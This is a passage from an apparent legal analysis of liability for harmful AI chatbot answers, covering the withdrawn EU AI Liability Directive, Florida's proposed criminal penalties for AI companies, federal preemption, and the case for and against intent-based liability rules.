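In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have kept the requirement of fault but made part of the proof easier. It also proposed a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers defects without requiring fault. The EU adopted the product directive but withdrew the AI directive.

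The withdrawn proposal addressed cases where a claimant could show that a company had been careless and that its chatbot's answer had harmed him, but not that the carelessness had produced the answer. It would have let a court presume this link if the claimant proved the company's fault and showed that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. The company could then have tried to disprove the link.

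This might have changed the result for the man in the version where the missing safeguard would have prevented half of the injuries. Under the ordinary test, he loses if that statistic is his only evidence. With the presumption, the company would have had to show that the chatbot would probably have given him the same answer even with the safeguard. He would still have needed doctors to prove that stopping the drug caused the stroke.

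However, he might not have qualified for the presumption. For systems outside the EU's high-risk category, it applied only where a court considered the link excessively difficult to prove. The company could have argued that the link was not that hard to prove, because any expert could run the conversation 100 times with the safeguard switched on. The presumption would have been most useful where the company had retired the model and nobody could run it.

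The proposal also had critics who supported regulation in principle. In *Restraining ChatGPT* (2023), Sarel examined the EU's plans using the economics of accident law, which studies how liability affects the precautions people take, how much risky activity they engage in, and what information they seek. He warned that tying liability to regulatory duties could lead companies to over-comply just to avoid lawsuits. He also objected that the EU was drawing an artificial distinction between harm caused by defective AI and other harm caused by AI.

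That separation remains despite the withdrawal. The man can use the product directive if he persuades a court that the missing question was a defect. The woman with the $9,000 tax penalty could not use it even if she lived in the EU, because it does not cover purely financial loss. She would have to rely on her own country's fault rules, without the presumption.

### A crime with no stated mental element

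On September 8, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI helps commit crimes. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* describes a rule that would make companies liable if they own, control or supply an AI product involved in a crime. The rule would target companies with "practical control" over the system's design, training, deployment and safety settings.

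Practical control determines who the defendant is, but not what the defendant must have known. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office did not release the full text of the legislation or specify what level of knowledge or intent liability would require. The office quoted Uthmeier as saying that a company whose product takes part in a crime "is not a bystander", which sounds close to strict liability.

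Uthmeier's other remarks that day suggested a rule based on what executives knew and intended. Perry (2026), in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, reports that nobody had drafted the legislation yet, and that Uthmeier asked about the executives' intent ("What intentionality was there?") and how aware they were of the crimes. According to Law360, he had said in April that his decision about charging OpenAI would depend on its internal policies and training materials. Those records would matter little if the product's role in the crime were enough to justify charges.

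The nephew who hid his uncle's pills shows how much depends on the drafting:

| Mental state in the statute | When the company would be guilty |
|---|---|
| None | Whenever the chatbot's answer helped the nephew, even if his question looked innocent |
| Recklessness | If a senior executive knew that the chatbot helped users who announced plans to hurt people, and allowed it to continue without a good reason |
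| Knowledge | If somebody whose knowledge counts as the company's had read the conversation and understood the plan |
| Purpose | If somebody whose intent counts as the company's wanted the uncle to come to harm |

A statute without any mental element would make it risky for companies to give warnings that protect patients. Courts might read a mental element into a statute that does not mention one. In *Chicone v. State* (1996), Florida's Supreme Court read a requirement of guilty knowledge into a drug possession law, though the legislature later changed the rule for drug cases. But a company should not have to wait for an appeal to find out whether answering a question was a crime.

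The recklessness version seems the most workable. The *Model Penal Code* already has suitable wording, under which a company can be guilty of an offence if its board or a senior manager authorised or "recklessly tolerated" it. A prosecutor would need evidence about particular executives but would not have to show that any of them wanted the crime to happen.

Uthmeier's suggested penalties include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of business in Florida. Payments to victims would be an advantage over the Texas Act. A monitor could also require a company to correct a fault, which a fine alone does not do.

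Another part of the plan is more relevant to the man with the stroke. *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier wants to hold chatbots liable for giving medical advice, and to develop rules with the state Board of Medicine on practising medicine without a licence. California's ban on AI systems that imply they are licensed health professionals applies without proof of intent, and a Florida licensing rule could too. Florida's legislature will not consider any of this until its regular session begins in March, unless the governor or legislative leaders call a special session.

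### Federal pressure on state rules

Federal law could override state laws like these. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that called for AI to be regulated only at the federal level, according to Axios' *Inside Florida's push to regulate AI* (2026). Axios reported that the order conflicted with a Florida bill that would give parents control over their children's use of AI and require companies to tell consumers when they are talking to a chatbot.

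An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute or end a negligence claim. Congress can override state law, as it did with Section 230, although that statute is poorly suited to text that a company's own model generates. A federal agency can also override state law if it uses powers that Congress has given it.

Two Supreme Court cases on medical products show that the wording of a federal statute can determine whether patients' state-law claims succeed. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a catheter that had burst during heart surgery. Congress had expressly barred states from adding to the federal requirements for approved devices, and the court held that this defeated his state-law claims. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician had lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The court upheld her damages award even though a federal agency had approved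 the drug's label, because Congress had not included a similar bar for prescription drugs.

A federal AI law could therefore set safety standards for chatbots and still let the man sue. It could also bar his claim with a single provision, even if it gave him no other remedy.

Federal pressure can influence states without overriding their laws. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes a federal lawsuit that challenged Colorado's 2024 act as unconstitutional. A court paused enforcement because the state was likely to replace the act, without finding it invalid. Colorado then replaced the act, but the Federal Trade Commission still objected. Arnold & Porter also reports that several other states have recently scaled back or blocked AI laws.

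Illinois's SB 3444 would have lapsed entirely if the federal government had set overlapping requirements for frontier developers. Developers would then have lost their immunity under the act and become liable for negligence again, unless the federal rules included their own liability shield.

### The blood-thinner case under each standard

The table shows what each type of rule would do for the man in the basic version of the case if it applied where he lived.

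| Rule | Fault required | Who can use it | Position in December 2026 | Effect on his case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 | Intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime | The attorney general | In force | None, so he relies on ordinary negligence |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Intent or recklessness, for catastrophes | Developers, as a defence | Returned to committee in May 2026 | None, because one stroke is far below the threshold |
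| Colorado section 6-1-1707 | Relative fault, for discrimination | People with a discrimination claim | Applies from January 1, 2027 | None |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Fault, with a presumed link to the output | Injured people | Withdrawn | It might have helped him connect the company's carelessness with the answer |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect, without fault | Injured people | Applies to products marketed after December 9, 2026 | He can recover if the missing question counts as a defect |
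| Florida's criminal proposal | Not specified | Prosecutors | No text published when it was announced | None, since stopping the drug was not a crime |

None of the four American measures would help him, even with the tester's report, though the report would still strengthen a claim for punitive damages under ordinary tort law. Legislators have concentrated on suicide, crime, discrimination and catastrophe, and liability for a wrong answer to a routine medical question still depends mainly on rules that judges developed for people and products.

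### For and against requiring intent

Supporters of an intent requirement mostly argue that it is better for innovation. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Gov. Abbott Signs AI Measure to Prevent Potential Abuse* (2025) reports that the sponsor of the Texas Act had earlier dropped a bill modelled on Colorado's 2024 act, which fellow Republicans considered too restrictive. Mondaq's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* contrasts Colorado's duty of care with Texas's focus on specific harms and intentional conduct. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought even the narrower act would hinder development and urged Governor Abbott to veto it.

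Their argument is strongest on predictability. A developer cannot predict what a jury will think reasonable for a machine that answers millions of different questions, but it knows whether it is trying to hurt anybody. A small company may be unable to afford even a lawsuit it would win. If it responds by refusing medical questions, some patients will lose good advice, and courts rarely hear about these losses. Volokh's worry about chilling speech supports the same conclusion.

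Deterrence is the main difficulty. In the earlier example, having the chatbot ask why a patient took his drug would cost the company $500,000 a month and prevent $1 million a month in injuries. If the company is liable for negligence, it saves money by adding the question. If it is liable only for harm it intends, it saves $500,000 a month by leaving the question out, while its users bear the $1 million in losses. It might still add the question to protect its reputation, but it would have no legal incentive to do so.

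A recklessness standard does better, but only if someone at the company knows about the danger. The company in the example would be at risk of liability once the tester had sent her report, and at much less risk if it had never hired her. Henderson and colleagues raised a similar problem with rules based on knowledge. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring independent tests, as Illinois does for the largest developers, or by treating a deliberate failure to test as recklessness.

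Requiring intent would also leave most victims without compensation, since companies seldom want to injure their users. Even if a victim could prove intent, the insurer might not have to pay. Nguyen and colleagues instead propose joint and several liability, which would make it easier for victims to collect. In their example, a victim is 1% at fault for a $100,000 loss, a rich defendant is also 1% at fault, and a poorer defendant is 98% at fault. The victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. This protects the victim if the poorer defendant cannot pay, but it is harsh on a company that played such a small part. R Street's worry about innovation is a stronger objection to this rule than to ordinary negligence.

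Plaintiffs struggle to show what a company intended, which is partly why Ayres and Balkin would require reasonable care instead. But reasonable care is expensive to prove too, because experts have to reconstruct the model's behaviour and argue about safer designs. An intent rule would make many cases cheaper, mainly because they would end early.

The strength of these arguments depends on what the rule does. Requiring a guilty mind is easy to justify before a state convicts a company or shuts it down, and Florida's proposal would be fairer with such a requirement. The requirement also does little harm in the Texas Act, which leaves negligence claims alone. The case for it is much weaker in a liability shield like SB 3444, because injured people would lose an existing claim and gain only the right to read the developer's safety documents.
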